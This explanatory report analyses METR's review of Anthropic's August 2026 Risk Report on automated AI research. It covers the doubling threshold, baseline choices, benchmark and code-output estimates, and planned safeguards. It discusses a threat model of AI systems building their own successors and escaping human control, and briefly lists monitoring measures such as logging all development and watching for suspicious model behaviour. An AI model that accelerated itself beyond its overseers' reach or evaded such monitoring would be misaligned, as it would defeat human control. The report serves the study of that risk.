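# METR's Review of the Automated-Research Risk Section in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

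## What did METR review, and why does automated AI research count as a risk?

In November 2026, the nonprofit METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). That section covers the danger that AI could automate research and development (R&D), above all research on AI itself. METR agreed with Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, that the models the company had in mid-July 2026 carried a low risk of catastrophe. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already exceeded a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning, though Anthropic believed they had not reached it.

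The two halves are compatible because the threshold concerns the pace of AI progress, and it is only useful as a warning if it is crossed before models become dangerous. Anthropic set it at roughly a doubling of that pace, which a company can reach while its current models are still too weak or too well guarded to cause a disaster.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is based in Berkeley, California. It tests the most capable AI models and examines their developers' claims about risk. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in trial risk assessments. These companies also give METR free access to their models, so it depends to some degree on the companies it evaluates.

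Anthropic made the commitments at issue in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which dates from September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version defined levels of AI capability, set required safeguards for each level, and committed Anthropic to pause if a model was about to reach a level before its safeguards were ready. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force for the review, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8 and has chapters on Risk Reports and their external review.

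Anthropic periodically publishes a Risk Report, which assesses how much catastrophic risk its models pose, given their capabilities and the protections around them. The August 2026 *Risk Report* is 186 pages long and covers three threats: misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions), automated R&D, and the production of chemical and biological weapons. METR's November review is about automated R&D.

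### From faster research to catastrophe

The argument starts from a shift of work from people to AI, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides into stages. Until 2023, people wrote the company's code and documents. Chatbots then began to supply short snippets, and from 2025 coding agents wrote and edited whole files. Agents now run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, which Anthropic does not date, agents would build and train new models.

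As AI takes on more of this work, progress speeds up, but by much less than the work does. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that AI can cut the preparation of an experiment to a few hours, but the researcher may then have to wait for a model to finish training. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quantifies the gap by treating a model's capability as the product of the computing power spent on training and the efficiency of the methods that use it. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment.) When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Suppose each contributes one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. To double the total to four while computing power grows as before, methods must contribute three units, triple their earlier rate. If methods had contributed two-thirds of the growth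 to begin with, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

Labor is in turn only one input to better methods, since researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that the two inputs matter equally, so the rate of discovery varies with the square root of the product of labor and experimental computing power. If that computing power stays fixed, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times the labor. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that AI would have to make researchers four to nine times as productive to double the overall pace of progress. The exact figures depend on a very simple model, but the conclusion that progress speeds up by less than researchers' productivity is more robust.

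The speedup could then compound, because a better model is also better at helping to build the next one. But faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, and each further gain takes more work. Nobody has settled which effect is stronger. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models, many years of progress at the present rate happen within months.

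Faster AI research becomes dangerous when testing and oversight don't speed up with it. If a hypothetical company needs three months to test a new model and add safeguards, doubling the pace of its research means it makes six months' worth of progress in that time instead of three. Its test results then describe a system further behind the one in use. Legislatures, regulators and outside reviewers have the same problem, but they take even longer to respond. Among the possible harms, Anthropic names the loss of human control over AI systems that build their own successors, and METR points to national security and the disruption caused by such rapid change.

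How much this matters depends partly on whether AI also speeds up protective work. If it sped up safety research by the same factor, a laboratory might keep its safeguards in step with its models. Institutions outside the laboratory would benefit less, because they have to learn about a model before they can respond to it and they still deliberate at human speed.

The chain can hold even if AI speeds up researchers without fully replacing them. Under full automation, models would take research from idea to finished system without human researchers, while under partial acceleration people still choose the problems and judge the results but get through them much faster. A company can truthfully report that no model could replace its senior scientists and still be progressing at twice its old rate. METR (2026) raised this objection in its review of the previous Risk Report, from February, saying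 that Anthropic's argument had missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic's wider definition of the threat includes both systems that fully automate the work of large, first-rate research teams and systems that otherwise accelerate it dramatically.

That definition also covers research in fields other than AI, whereas the warning line that METR examined concerns only the pace of AI progress. Watching AI research first is practical because an AI laboratory sees its own researchers at work every day and has no such view of a weapons program or a chemical firm. AI research also produces the tools that would speed up other fields, so it should usually accelerate before they do. However, its pace is an imperfect guide to theirs. Rapid progress in AI does not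 make a slow physical experiment run faster, and a specialized model could transform one science while AI research continued as before.

### The models under review

METR's phrase "July 15th models" refers to the Anthropic models that the August report covers. The three most relevant here are Claude Mythos 5, which was the most capable model Anthropic had publicly named, and two internal models that Anthropic calls Model 1 and Model 2. According to thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic describes Model 1 as broadly similar to Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, and Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic also says Model 2 is a smaller advance than Mythos Preview was over Claude Opus 4.6 earlier in the year.

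Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2. Keeping a model in-house would reduce exposure to many kinds of AI risk, but it changes little for automated research, which happens in-house. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks. An outsider who dates progress by public launches would miss this work. Brinsa reports that METR therefore used the date on which a model became available to most Anthropic employees, which puts released and unreleased models on one timeline.

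### Measuring pace with a single score

The main public measure used in this dispute to judge whether progress has doubled is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI designed the original index to combine results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number.

A plain average of test scores would do this badly, because a model that scores 95% on a test has almost no room to show improvement. The usual remedy is to assign each test a difficulty, then find the ability level that best fits a model's results across all the tests. In an invented example, three models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 take an easy, a medium and a hard test, with difficulties of −2, 0 and 2. A model of ability *a* solves a share 1 / (1 + e^(*d* − *a*)) of a test of difficulty *d*. The index is 100 plus ten times the model's ability.

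| Invented model | Date | Easy test | Middling test | Hard test | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2024 | 88% | 50% | 12% | 100 |
| B | January 2025 | 95% | 73% | 27% | 110 |
| C | July 2025 | 98% | 88% | 50% | 120 |

Progress seems to be slowing on the easy test and speeding up on the hard one. The index rises 10 points in the first year and another 10 in the following six months, so its slope goes from 10 points a year to 20. Dividing the recent slope by the earlier one gives an acceleration factor of 2. The plain average of the three tests would give about 1.8, because the models already answer nearly all of the easy test's questions correctly.

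The index's units are arbitrary, so a score of 120 does not mean that a model is 20% more capable than one scoring 100. Stretching the whole scale evenly doesn't change the acceleration factor, because both slopes change in proportion. But stretching only the upper end makes the recent slope steeper, which increases the measured acceleration even though the test results are the same. Any claim that the rate of progress has doubled on such an index therefore depends on assumptions about how much harder the hard tests are than the easy ones.

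The July models differed little on AECI. 新智元's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026), a Chinese news story that took its figures from an online commentator, gives scores of 158.91 for Mythos Preview, 161.29 for Mythos 5 and 162.79 for Model 2. Thezvi estimated that the 1.5-point gap between the last two represented only about a month of progress, but suspected that it understated Model 2's ability, because Anthropic may not have trained the model for general skills. Model 2 had a larger lead on a set of tasks meant to show how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, which supports that suspicion. It scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5, which did worse than Mythos Preview on these tasks despite its higher AECI score. AECI measures overall progress on tasks that a grader can mark, so it is a less direct guide to how useful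 a model is in a laboratory.

### From July to November

The August report, which Anthropic published on August 14, 2026, describes the company's models as of July 15. METR had access to Anthropic's internal evidence from August 12 through October 29. According to Brinsa, METR saw unreleased models' benchmark scores, studied Anthropic's measurements from training, and could ask the company's researchers how to interpret the figures. METR also read a private version of the Risk Report. It did not ask to use the unreleased models and was not given access to them.

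On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". It reasoned that outsiders need to hold it to account but that it cannot publish everything they would need to see. Not all of METR's work on the August report involved this level of access. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the internal version of the report, and they called the review relatively lightweight.

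The review of the automated R&D section followed on November 5, sixteen weeks after the date its verdict applies to. If Anthropic was moving at twice its former pace, it made as much progress in those sixteen weeks as it would previously have made in thirty-two.

METR released a second document the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It came out of the same period of access but assesses how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work by October. This was the document that made the news. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) led with the assessment's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. That figure describes the company about three months after the July date that the review's verdict depends on.

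## What does Anthropic's warning threshold for AI research speed require?

The threshold comes from a table of dangerous capabilities in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The relevant entry, "Automated R&D in key domains", applies to fields where rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. For now it evaluates only AI research, partly because current AI is probably well suited to that work.

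Anthropic will consider the threshold met if it determines that either of two things has happened. One is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" in the pace of AI progress, which is what METR's early-warning threshold refers to. It has two conditions:

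- Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in AI's overall capabilities. The comparison is with both the rate it would expect and the fastest extended rate it has seen without significant help from AI.
- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, such that progress will probably accelerate further if the trend continues.

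"Early warning" is METR's description. Anthropic has no earlier threshold for automated research, though it says in the policy that it may make sense to add one that is easier to measure and triggers lighter precautions.

### What counts as doubling

Anthropic uses "doubling" to mean making as much progress in one year as the baseline rate would produce in two. In its example, computing power for training and the efficiency of the methods that use it each triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years multiply to an 81-fold gain, so a company moving at double the pace would make an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold gain. On an index such as AECI, the same change would appear as twice as many points per year, if every ninefold gain adds the same number of points.

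A forecast is enough to meet the threshold, because Anthropic can "observe or expect" the doubling. The policy doesn't specify how far ahead the forecast may look, how confident Anthropic must be, or which index to use. It also leaves open whether the threshold concerns the capabilities of Anthropic's own models or those of the whole industry. METR's October assessment measured progress at Anthropic, which could outpace the industry's if the company keeps its best models in-house.

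### How the baseline changes the answer

Suppose an invented company's best model scores 110 on an AECI-style index in January 2023, 119 in January 2024, 132 in January 2025 and 143 in July 2025. The last gain is 11 points in half a year, or 22 points a year. Dividing 22 by the slope of an earlier period gives the acceleration factor, but the answer depends on the period:

| Baseline period (invented) | Points gained per year | Acceleration factor |
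|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9 | 2.4 |
| 2023 and 2024 together | 11 | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 13 | 1.7 |

The company's recent progress is the same in all three rows, but the company is above the threshold with the first baseline, exactly at it with the second and well below it with the third.

Anthropic's wording narrows the choice of baseline to the fastest extended rate, where "extended" means over at least three generations of models. If the invented company produced three generations a year, both years are long enough to qualify, and 2024 is the faster one, which gives a factor of 1.7. The three-generation minimum also prevents a single large gain from setting the baseline. Without that minimum, a 2024 model that gained 6 points in three months would set a baseline of 24 points a year, and the recent rate of 22 would look like a slowdown.

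But the baseline also has to come from a time when AI was not contributing much to the research. If the company's engineers already relied heavily on AI in 2024, the baseline becomes 2023 and the factor is 2.4. So whether the threshold is met can depend on whether AI's help in a single year was "significant". Anthropic does not define that word, and the policy gives no cutoff date.

The same difficulty affects real measurements. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), gives the baseline of METR's October assessment as March 2024 to October 2025. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same.) Cotra says the comparison is with the twelve months before October 2025. Both periods include most of 2025, when coding agents were already writing whole files at Anthropic. If that help was significant,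 the baseline is too fast, and the measured factor is lower than the policy's definition would give. But an average over nineteen months may be slower than the fastest stretch within it, which would raise the factor.

Small differences in recent scores can also change the result. If the invented company's last model had scored 141.5 instead of 143, its recent pace would be 19 points a year, and the factor in the middle row would fall from 2.0 to 1.7. Mythos 5 and Model 2 are 1.5 points apart on the real AECI. A single score can change the result more when the recent period is shorter, and Anthropic sets a minimum length for the baseline but not for the recent period. The result also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz notes that adding unreleased models raised a later estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

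### Attributing the doubling to AI

Progress can double without any help from AI. In Anthropic's ninefold example, a company could keep tripling the efficiency of its methods each year but increase its training compute 27-fold, reaching an 81-fold gain just by spending more. The second condition rules this out, along with doublings from extra staff or a general rise in productivity.

The condition only requires it to be "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so Anthropic can't deny that the threshold has been crossed just because the cause is uncertain. But the same entry describes dramatic acceleration as having causes that "likely relate" to automation, which is a stricter test. The requirement that the trend should probably lead to further acceleration could also exclude a one-off gain. For example, if an AI tool took over most of the coding and then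 stopped improving, the pace might double for a while and then settle.

The first condition complicates the question of cause because it also involves the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Suppose the invented company used AI heavily in 2024, so that its historical rate is 9 points a year, and new data centers would have raised that rate to 15 without any AI. Its actual pace is 22. AI then accounts for 7 of the 13 extra points, which is surely a substantial part. The pace is 2.4 times the historical rate but only about 1.5 times the expected rate, so on a literal reading, the company has not crossed the threshold.

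Cotra's summary of the threshold uses only the historical comparison, and on that version Anthropic has crossed it. The literal reading is the more natural reading of Anthropic's sentence, although it awkwardly makes AI responsible for a full doubling under the first condition and only for a substantial part of one under the second. On the literal reading, a measured factor of 2 over some past period, even with most of the increase due to AI, would not settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Someone would also have to estimate how fast Anthropic would be moving without AI, which nobody can observe directly.

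### Uplift, research speed and capability progress

The threshold concerns the pace of capability progress, or how quickly the models themselves improve, and Anthropic notes that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same thing. Reports of AI speeding up research often concern something else. Common examples are uplift, which is how many times faster people do their own work with AI, and the speed of research, which is how quickly a company finds better methods.

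Cotra's simple model shows how far apart the three can be:

| Quantity | Value when capability progress doubles, in Cotra's model |
|---|---|
| Researchers' uplift | About 4 to 9 |
| Speed of research | About 2 to 3 |
| Pace of capability progress | 2 |

Under the same model, if AI doubles researchers' productivity and the computing power for experiments grows as before, research speeds up by a factor of the square root of two, or about 41%. If better methods supply between half and two-thirds of overall progress, capability progress then speeds up by only 21% to 28%. A laboratory whose staff had become twice as productive could therefore still be far from the threshold.

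Cotra points out that an uplift of 10 is a larger gain than turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people working together do not get ten times as much done. It is more as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passed outside. Cotra thinks Anthropic may need an uplift of about that size to sustain a doubled pace. The human workforce grows no faster than before, so as the easier discoveries run out, AI has to help more and more just to stop progress from slowing down. A doubled pace therefore doesn't guarantee that the trend will lead to further acceleration, which Anthropic requires.

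Anthropic's staff informally put their uplift from internal models at about 12, according to Cotra. In Cotra's model, doubling the pace of research requires roughly that much uplift. Mistaking the uplift for the acceleration factor would put the company at six times the threshold. Self-reports are also weak evidence, since people find it hard to judge how long a task would have taken them without AI.

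Counting code measures something different again, though it might seem more objective. Kwa, who has tried to infer researchers' uplift from the amount of code Anthropic produces, notes that faster coding can raise output only so far if the rest of the job is a strict bottleneck. Someone who spends half the week coding and the other half on work that AI can't speed up could at most double their output, even if coding took no time. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. More code also doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries, because a company may use it to test ideas that it previously would have considered not worth the effort.

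### How the threshold has changed

In October 2024, Anthropic introduced an AI research threshold for systems that could "significantly advance AI development". In March 2025 it divided this into two levels. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher level if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". (Effective scaling combines growth in computing power with improvements in methods, as in the ninefold example.) By July 2026, Anthropic had removed the lower level. The current test for full automation covers the whole research staff, not just junior researchers.

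Anthropic revised this threshold twice after the general rewrite of February 2026. It described the April 2 changes as mostly clarifications but acknowledged that some were substantive. The July 8 revision dealt with a case that had come up in discussion, in which AI makes progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stays constant or falls because something else is slowing it.

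In a hypothetical version of this case, a company has long gained 10 points a year. A chip shortage would have cut that to 4, but AI keeps it at 10, which is 2.5 times what it would have been. Under the July wording, the company has not crossed the threshold, because 10 points is not double its fastest past rate.

Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", which it says has been hard to pin down. If other factors keep canceling out AI's contribution, there may be a strong case for expecting steady progress instead of a takeoff. The argument also fits the concern about pace, since safety testing falls no further behind when models improve at their usual rate. But the argument depends on those factors persisting. If the invented company's chip shortage ended, its progress could jump well above 10 points a year with little notice.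 Its AI would have been capable of producing that jump all along, so a warning based on AI's contribution alone would have come sooner.

The revision's timing is a separate concern, because it took effect one week before July 15, the date on which the August Risk Report judged Anthropic's models. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in August, called the new wording "harder to parse but fine", but objected to the wider pattern. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the lab will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore the crossing. The original idea was to agree in advance on how to respond to a certain event, but a company in a hurry to release a model can always find reasons why the event shouldn't count.

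Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, because otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones, but objects that they do it too readily, especially when a model is about to trigger a rule. Mowshowitz also expects laboratories to depart from their rules in the opposite direction, by treating an obviously dangerous model as having crossed the threshold when technically it hasn't. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz's piece on the February rewrite, had already described the new policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

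The policy's history gives this objection some support. Besides dropping the lower level for AI research, Anthropic in October 2024 downgraded its threshold for models that could copy themselves and operate independently to a checkpoint, which called for more testing but no longer automatically triggered stronger safeguards. Anthropic said that such abilities, at the level it had first considered, did not call for those safeguards. Anthropic may well have been right, but this is the kind of reasoning Mowshowitz warns about.

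In Anthropic's defense, it made the July change openly. It gave its reason in the policy's changelog, posted a marked-up comparison with the previous version, and included a section on the new threshold in the August Risk Report. The stated reason also concerns a real ambiguity, and the change excludes only a narrow case. The change would have helped Anthropic with the July 15th models only if its progress without AI had fallen below the old pace, so that AI was making up for a slowdown. If progress without AI had held steady, doubling the historical rate would also have meant doubling the progress Anthropic would have made without AI, so the change would have made no difference.

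A more serious test of the objection would come if Anthropic revised its policy after an outside reviewer had said the company might have crossed the threshold. Anthropic had not done so as of December 2, when it last updated its policy page, and the July version was still in force.

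## What did Anthropic claim in the August 2026 Risk Report?

On the threshold question, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa quotes this phrase from the public Risk Report and adds that Anthropic was less sure in the private version.

The claim is one step in a longer argument that the risk of catastrophe is low. Anthropic fears AI progress much faster than today's. It argues that its models can neither replace its research staff nor double the pace of their work, and that AI has sped up other fields even less. It also describes protections it wants to finish before its models reach the threshold. Because those protections are unfinished, the low risk rating depends mostly on evidence about what the models can do.

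### How fast progress would have to be

The scenario that worries Anthropic most is one in which AI research feeds on itself until a single year brings an "effective scaleup" of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold, according to passages that thezvi quotes. Measured against the Responsible Scaling Policy's example of a ninefold yearly gain from computing power and efficiency combined, the range looks like this:

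| Gain within one year | Years of progress at the ninefold rate |
|---|---|
| 9-fold | 1 |
| 81-fold (the doubled pace) | 2 |
| 1,000-fold | 3.1 |
| 10-billion-fold | 10.5 |

Anthropic therefore calls the threshold a "potential early warning, rather than evidence that the threat has already materialized". How early the warning comes depends on which end of its range is realistic. The upper end is far above a doubled pace, but the lower end is only about one and a half times as fast as a doubled pace. If the true yearly gain were thirtyfold instead of ninefold, a doubled pace would mean a 900-fold gain, which almost reaches the range.

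Anthropic's staff did not agree on a probability for this scenario. The company says only that effects this large are "at least plausible" once AI can automate nearly everything people do in research. One of its examples is an authoritarian government that builds a self-reinforcing lead in AI and turns it into a sudden advantage in war and surveillance. Thezvi complains that Anthropic briefly lists such dangers but doesn't work out what would happen once AI starts building AI.

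### Could the models replace Anthropic's researchers?

Anthropic believes that no model it had in July could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers". Its most concrete tests of research tasks are no longer much help in judging this, because its models now score close to the maximum. A low score would be good evidence that a model can't replace a researcher, but a high score doesn't show that it can, because the job is much broader than the tests.

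Anthropic also has a harder test, CoBench. According to 机器之心's *刚刚，Anthropic报告泄露Model 2* (2026), a Chinese account of the Risk Report, it consists of 449 real problems from Anthropic's own research and development. In each problem, the model has to find the root cause of a fault that Anthropic's engineers later solved, using only the code, logs, internal messages and documents that existed at a given point before then. Anthropic estimates that a system able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85%.

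| | CoBench score | Equivalent number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% | 226 |
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% | 246 |
| Model 2 | 62.8% | 282 |
| Anthropic's minimum for replacing staff | 85% | 382 |

Model 2 would have to solve about 100 more problems to reach the minimum, nearly three times as many as it gained over Mythos Preview. With 449 problems, a score has a margin of error of about plus or minus 4.6 percentage points, if the problems are a fair sample of the work. Chance therefore can't explain Model 2's shortfall, but it could easily explain the 4.5-point difference between Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview.

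Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, as thezvi notes. The scores therefore understate how much of the company's everyday troubleshooting the models can handle. The selection also puts Mythos Preview at a disadvantage, since it removes the problems that model is best at but not those the other two are best at. This may explain some of Model 2's lead, and it makes Mythos 5's worse performance than Mythos Preview's more surprising.

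Finding the cause of a fault is also only part of a researcher's job. Every CoBench problem starts with a known fault whose cause an engineer has already found. Researchers must also decide which questions are worth months of work and recognize when an apparently successful experiment is misleading. Even a model that scored above 85% might be unable to do these things, which is presumably why Anthropic treats the figure as a minimum.

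The larger limitation is that replacing the staff is only one of two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold. A model that finds the cause of half of all difficult faults within minutes could save engineers a lot of time while scoring far below 85%. CoBench provides fairly strong evidence that Model 2 could not replace the staff, but little evidence about whether people working with it had doubled their pace.

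Anthropic also asked its staff whether Mythos Preview could already replace a junior research scientist or engineer, and 机器之心 reports that only one of 18 people thought it could. The model still had trouble managing vague week-long tasks, understanding the organization's priorities, checking results and judging which research was worthwhile. With so few respondents, the share of the wider staff who thought it could replace a junior colleague could be anywhere from almost none to about a quarter. The result also applies to Mythos Preview, not the stronger Model 2. Thezvi took from the report that a substantial number of engineers now thought AI might fully replace junior employees within several months.

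Anthropic acknowledges that it is less sure about the abilities of Model 2, its most capable model, than about those of its public models, because it did not run all of its usual pre-release tests on Model 2.

### Had AI doubled the pace?

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had not made its research twice as fast as the same work would have been without AI. The policy's threshold concerns the pace of model improvement, which AI should speed up by less than it speeds up research. If AI had not doubled the speed of research, it therefore had not doubled the pace of model improvement either.

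That would settle the matter on a literal reading of the policy, which requires twice the progress Anthropic would have made without AI. But if doubling the historical pace is enough, it would not quite settle the matter, because AI and new computing power could together double that pace even if AI alone had not.

Anthropic's evidence on the historical pace is AECI, its index of benchmark results. thezvi reports that Anthropic's Opus models follow the earlier trend, while its Mythos models are several months ahead of it. Anthropic accepts that the Mythos models were a jump but believes that AI assistance did not cause it. If Anthropic is right, the jump does not meet the policy's second condition, which requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of a doubling. AECI can't show whether Anthropic is right, because a better idea raises the index by the same amount whether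 or not AI helped a researcher reach it.

Anthropic estimated that Model 2 scored about 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on AECI, based on limited data and with a wide margin of error, and left it off the chart. The gain was smaller than the one from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5. This is only weak evidence against the jump being the start of a faster trend, especially as AECI may understate Model 2's ability.

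Thezvi finds it hard to reconcile AECI with everything else. The Opus models' position on the old trend line suggests that AI had barely accelerated progress, yet Anthropic says that AI was speeding up its research significantly. Both could be true if discoveries were getting harder at about the same rate as AI was helping, but thezvi calls that explanation "a stretch". A less strained possibility is that AI's help was still small while Anthropic was developing most of the models on the chart, and that it grew only in 2026. An index of finished models would then reflect the help late. Anthropic acknowledges a similar problem with its internal leading indicators, which lag behind events and could miss the latest acceleration.

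Anthropic's researchers gave a much higher figure when the company asked about their own productivity. 机器之心 reports that the geometric mean of their answers, which limits the influence of a few very high ones, was about 4 with Mythos Preview. Anthropic cautions that researchers prefer to give AI the tasks that suit it, so their experience of those tasks exaggerates the gain across the whole job. It also says that speeding up individual tasks doesn't speed up the entire research process by the same amount.

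Both cautions are reasonable, but Anthropic's conclusion depends on them less than it might seem. Cotra thinks that doubling the pace of progress requires a gain of four to nine times, so a true fourfold gain would be at the bottom of that range. The survey is compatible with Anthropic's conclusion, but if the answers were accurate, the company had little margin before reaching a doubled pace. The survey was also about Mythos Preview, so it can't show how much more Mythos 5 and Model 2 were helping by July.

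Anthropic's own wording had shifted in the same direction. In April, when it introduced Mythos Preview, it described its acceleration as "well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI and said the gains were mostly in engineering, not research judgment. By August, it said only that it had "not yet" reached that doubling.

### From lines of code to research speed

In August, Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code it merged into its production codebases, as Benzinga reported. An earlier Anthropic publication had put the share above 80%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. This is good evidence that Claude had become part of the company's daily work, but the share doesn't measure how much faster that work had become. If Claude writes 80% of the code, total output could be five times what it was, if people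 still write as much as before, or unchanged, if Claude only replaced code they would have written.

Total output is more informative. Anthropic had separately reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In an analysis on the forum LessWrong, Kwa uses that number to estimate how much more useful work the contributors did.

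Kwa first assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on other work, and that AI helps only with code. In the simplest economic model, Cobb–Douglas, their useful output is then the square root of the product of code and other work. Eight times as much code with the same other work gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output.

This model fixes how easily code can substitute for other work. A more general one lets that vary, using a number called the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when one kind of work can more easily take the place of the other. Solving Kwa's equations for an eightfold rise in code gives these results:

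| Elasticity of substitution | Speedup in coding itself | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 (the simplest model) | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

The last column barely changes. When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers who can code faster move their time to that other work, so an eightfold rise in code implies that coding has become far faster and freed a lot of time. When code is a good substitute, they spend more time coding, so a smaller speedup can explain the same rise.

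The result depends much more on the assumption that coding used to take half of researchers' time, and Kwa is quite uncertain about that share. In the simplest model, the uplift is 1.9 if the share was 30% and 4.3 if it was 70%. Kwa's figures would also be too low if AI helped with reading, planning or analysis, which it surely did to some extent.

The main objections concern whether a line of code is still worth as much as before. In an early-2025 METR trial, programmers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines to their finished work when they could use AI. Dividing by Kwa's rough central figure of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold and the uplift to 2.1. Kwa replies that longer code can't account for most of the growth, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level. Output then rose to 5.8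 times the old level in the next quarter, and then to 8 times.

Much of the new code may also be barely useful. People now build small tools and run minor checks that they would previously have skipped, and some may do so because working with AI is fun. A METR colleague of Kwa's considers it plausible that the code is 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it has very little value, which would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code. The simplest model would then give an uplift of 1.6. Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 and considers values below 2 possible but unlikely. The colleague is one of the METR staff who disagree with Kwa, and objects in particular to drawing so much from a single measure.

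Even Kwa's higher figures don't contradict Anthropic, because research speeds up by less than researchers do. Kwa borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, in which research speed varies with uplift raised to the power of 0.55:

| Assumption about the code | Researcher's uplift | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times as much real code | 1.6 | 1.3 |
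| Kwa's overall estimate | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 8 times as much real code | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 8 times, if coding once took 70% of researchers' time | 4.3 | 2.2 |

Only the last row is above 2, and it combines a high share of coding time with the generous assumption that every line is as valuable as before. The code figures are therefore consistent with Anthropic's statement that research was significantly faster but had not doubled in speed, though they are too imprecise to establish it. By the same formula, research speed doubles at an uplift of about 3.5, which Kwa thought Anthropic might reach within the next year or so.

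The growth in code also gives some support to Anthropic's view that AI did not cause the jump to Mythos. In late 2025, shortly before Mythos Preview came into use, code output per person was 2.5 times its earlier level. Even if all of that code was valuable, research would have been only about 1.3 times as fast, so AI probably contributed modestly to the models then in development. Code output rose steeply when Mythos Preview came into use, and any effect of that rise on research could appear only in later models.

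### Research outside AI

Anthropic also looked at other technologies in which sudden progress could be dangerous. It had less evidence about these, some of it from interviews. thezvi reports that one person in robotics estimated that AI had sped up research in the field by 10%. In biotechnology, language models had not yet shortened the development cycle much, because laboratories still had to wait for physical experiments and had not reorganized their work around AI. Anthropic also considered energy, semiconductors, weapons, neurotechnology and nanotechnology, where it was mostly too early to see an effect.

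A single estimate can't establish how fast a whole field is moving, and weapons researchers may be unable to say what they know. But a 10% gain is so far below a doubling that the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were badly wrong. Thezvi, who disputes much else in the Risk Report, isn't worried about this part and expects other fields to accelerate later than AI research.

### Unfinished protections

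The Responsible Scaling Policy lists protections that Anthropic plans to complete by the time its models reach the threshold:

- ambitious and unconventional security projects, meant to stop even the world's best-resourced attackers
- "eyes on everything", which means central logs of all critical AI development, with AI searching them for security threats and for suspicious behavior by people or models
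- systematic assessments of whether Claude behaves as intended, including study of its internal workings and attempts to fool the assessors' methods
- internal testers who are better at defeating Claude's safeguards than all the participants in Anthropic's public bug bounty programs put together

Thezvi describes Anthropic's progress on these as marginal, and other parts of the Risk Report show that much remained to be done. Anthropic's existing security is meant to keep out criminals and corporate spies, but it doesn't cover sophisticated insiders or governments with previously unknown hacking methods, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the document's security content.

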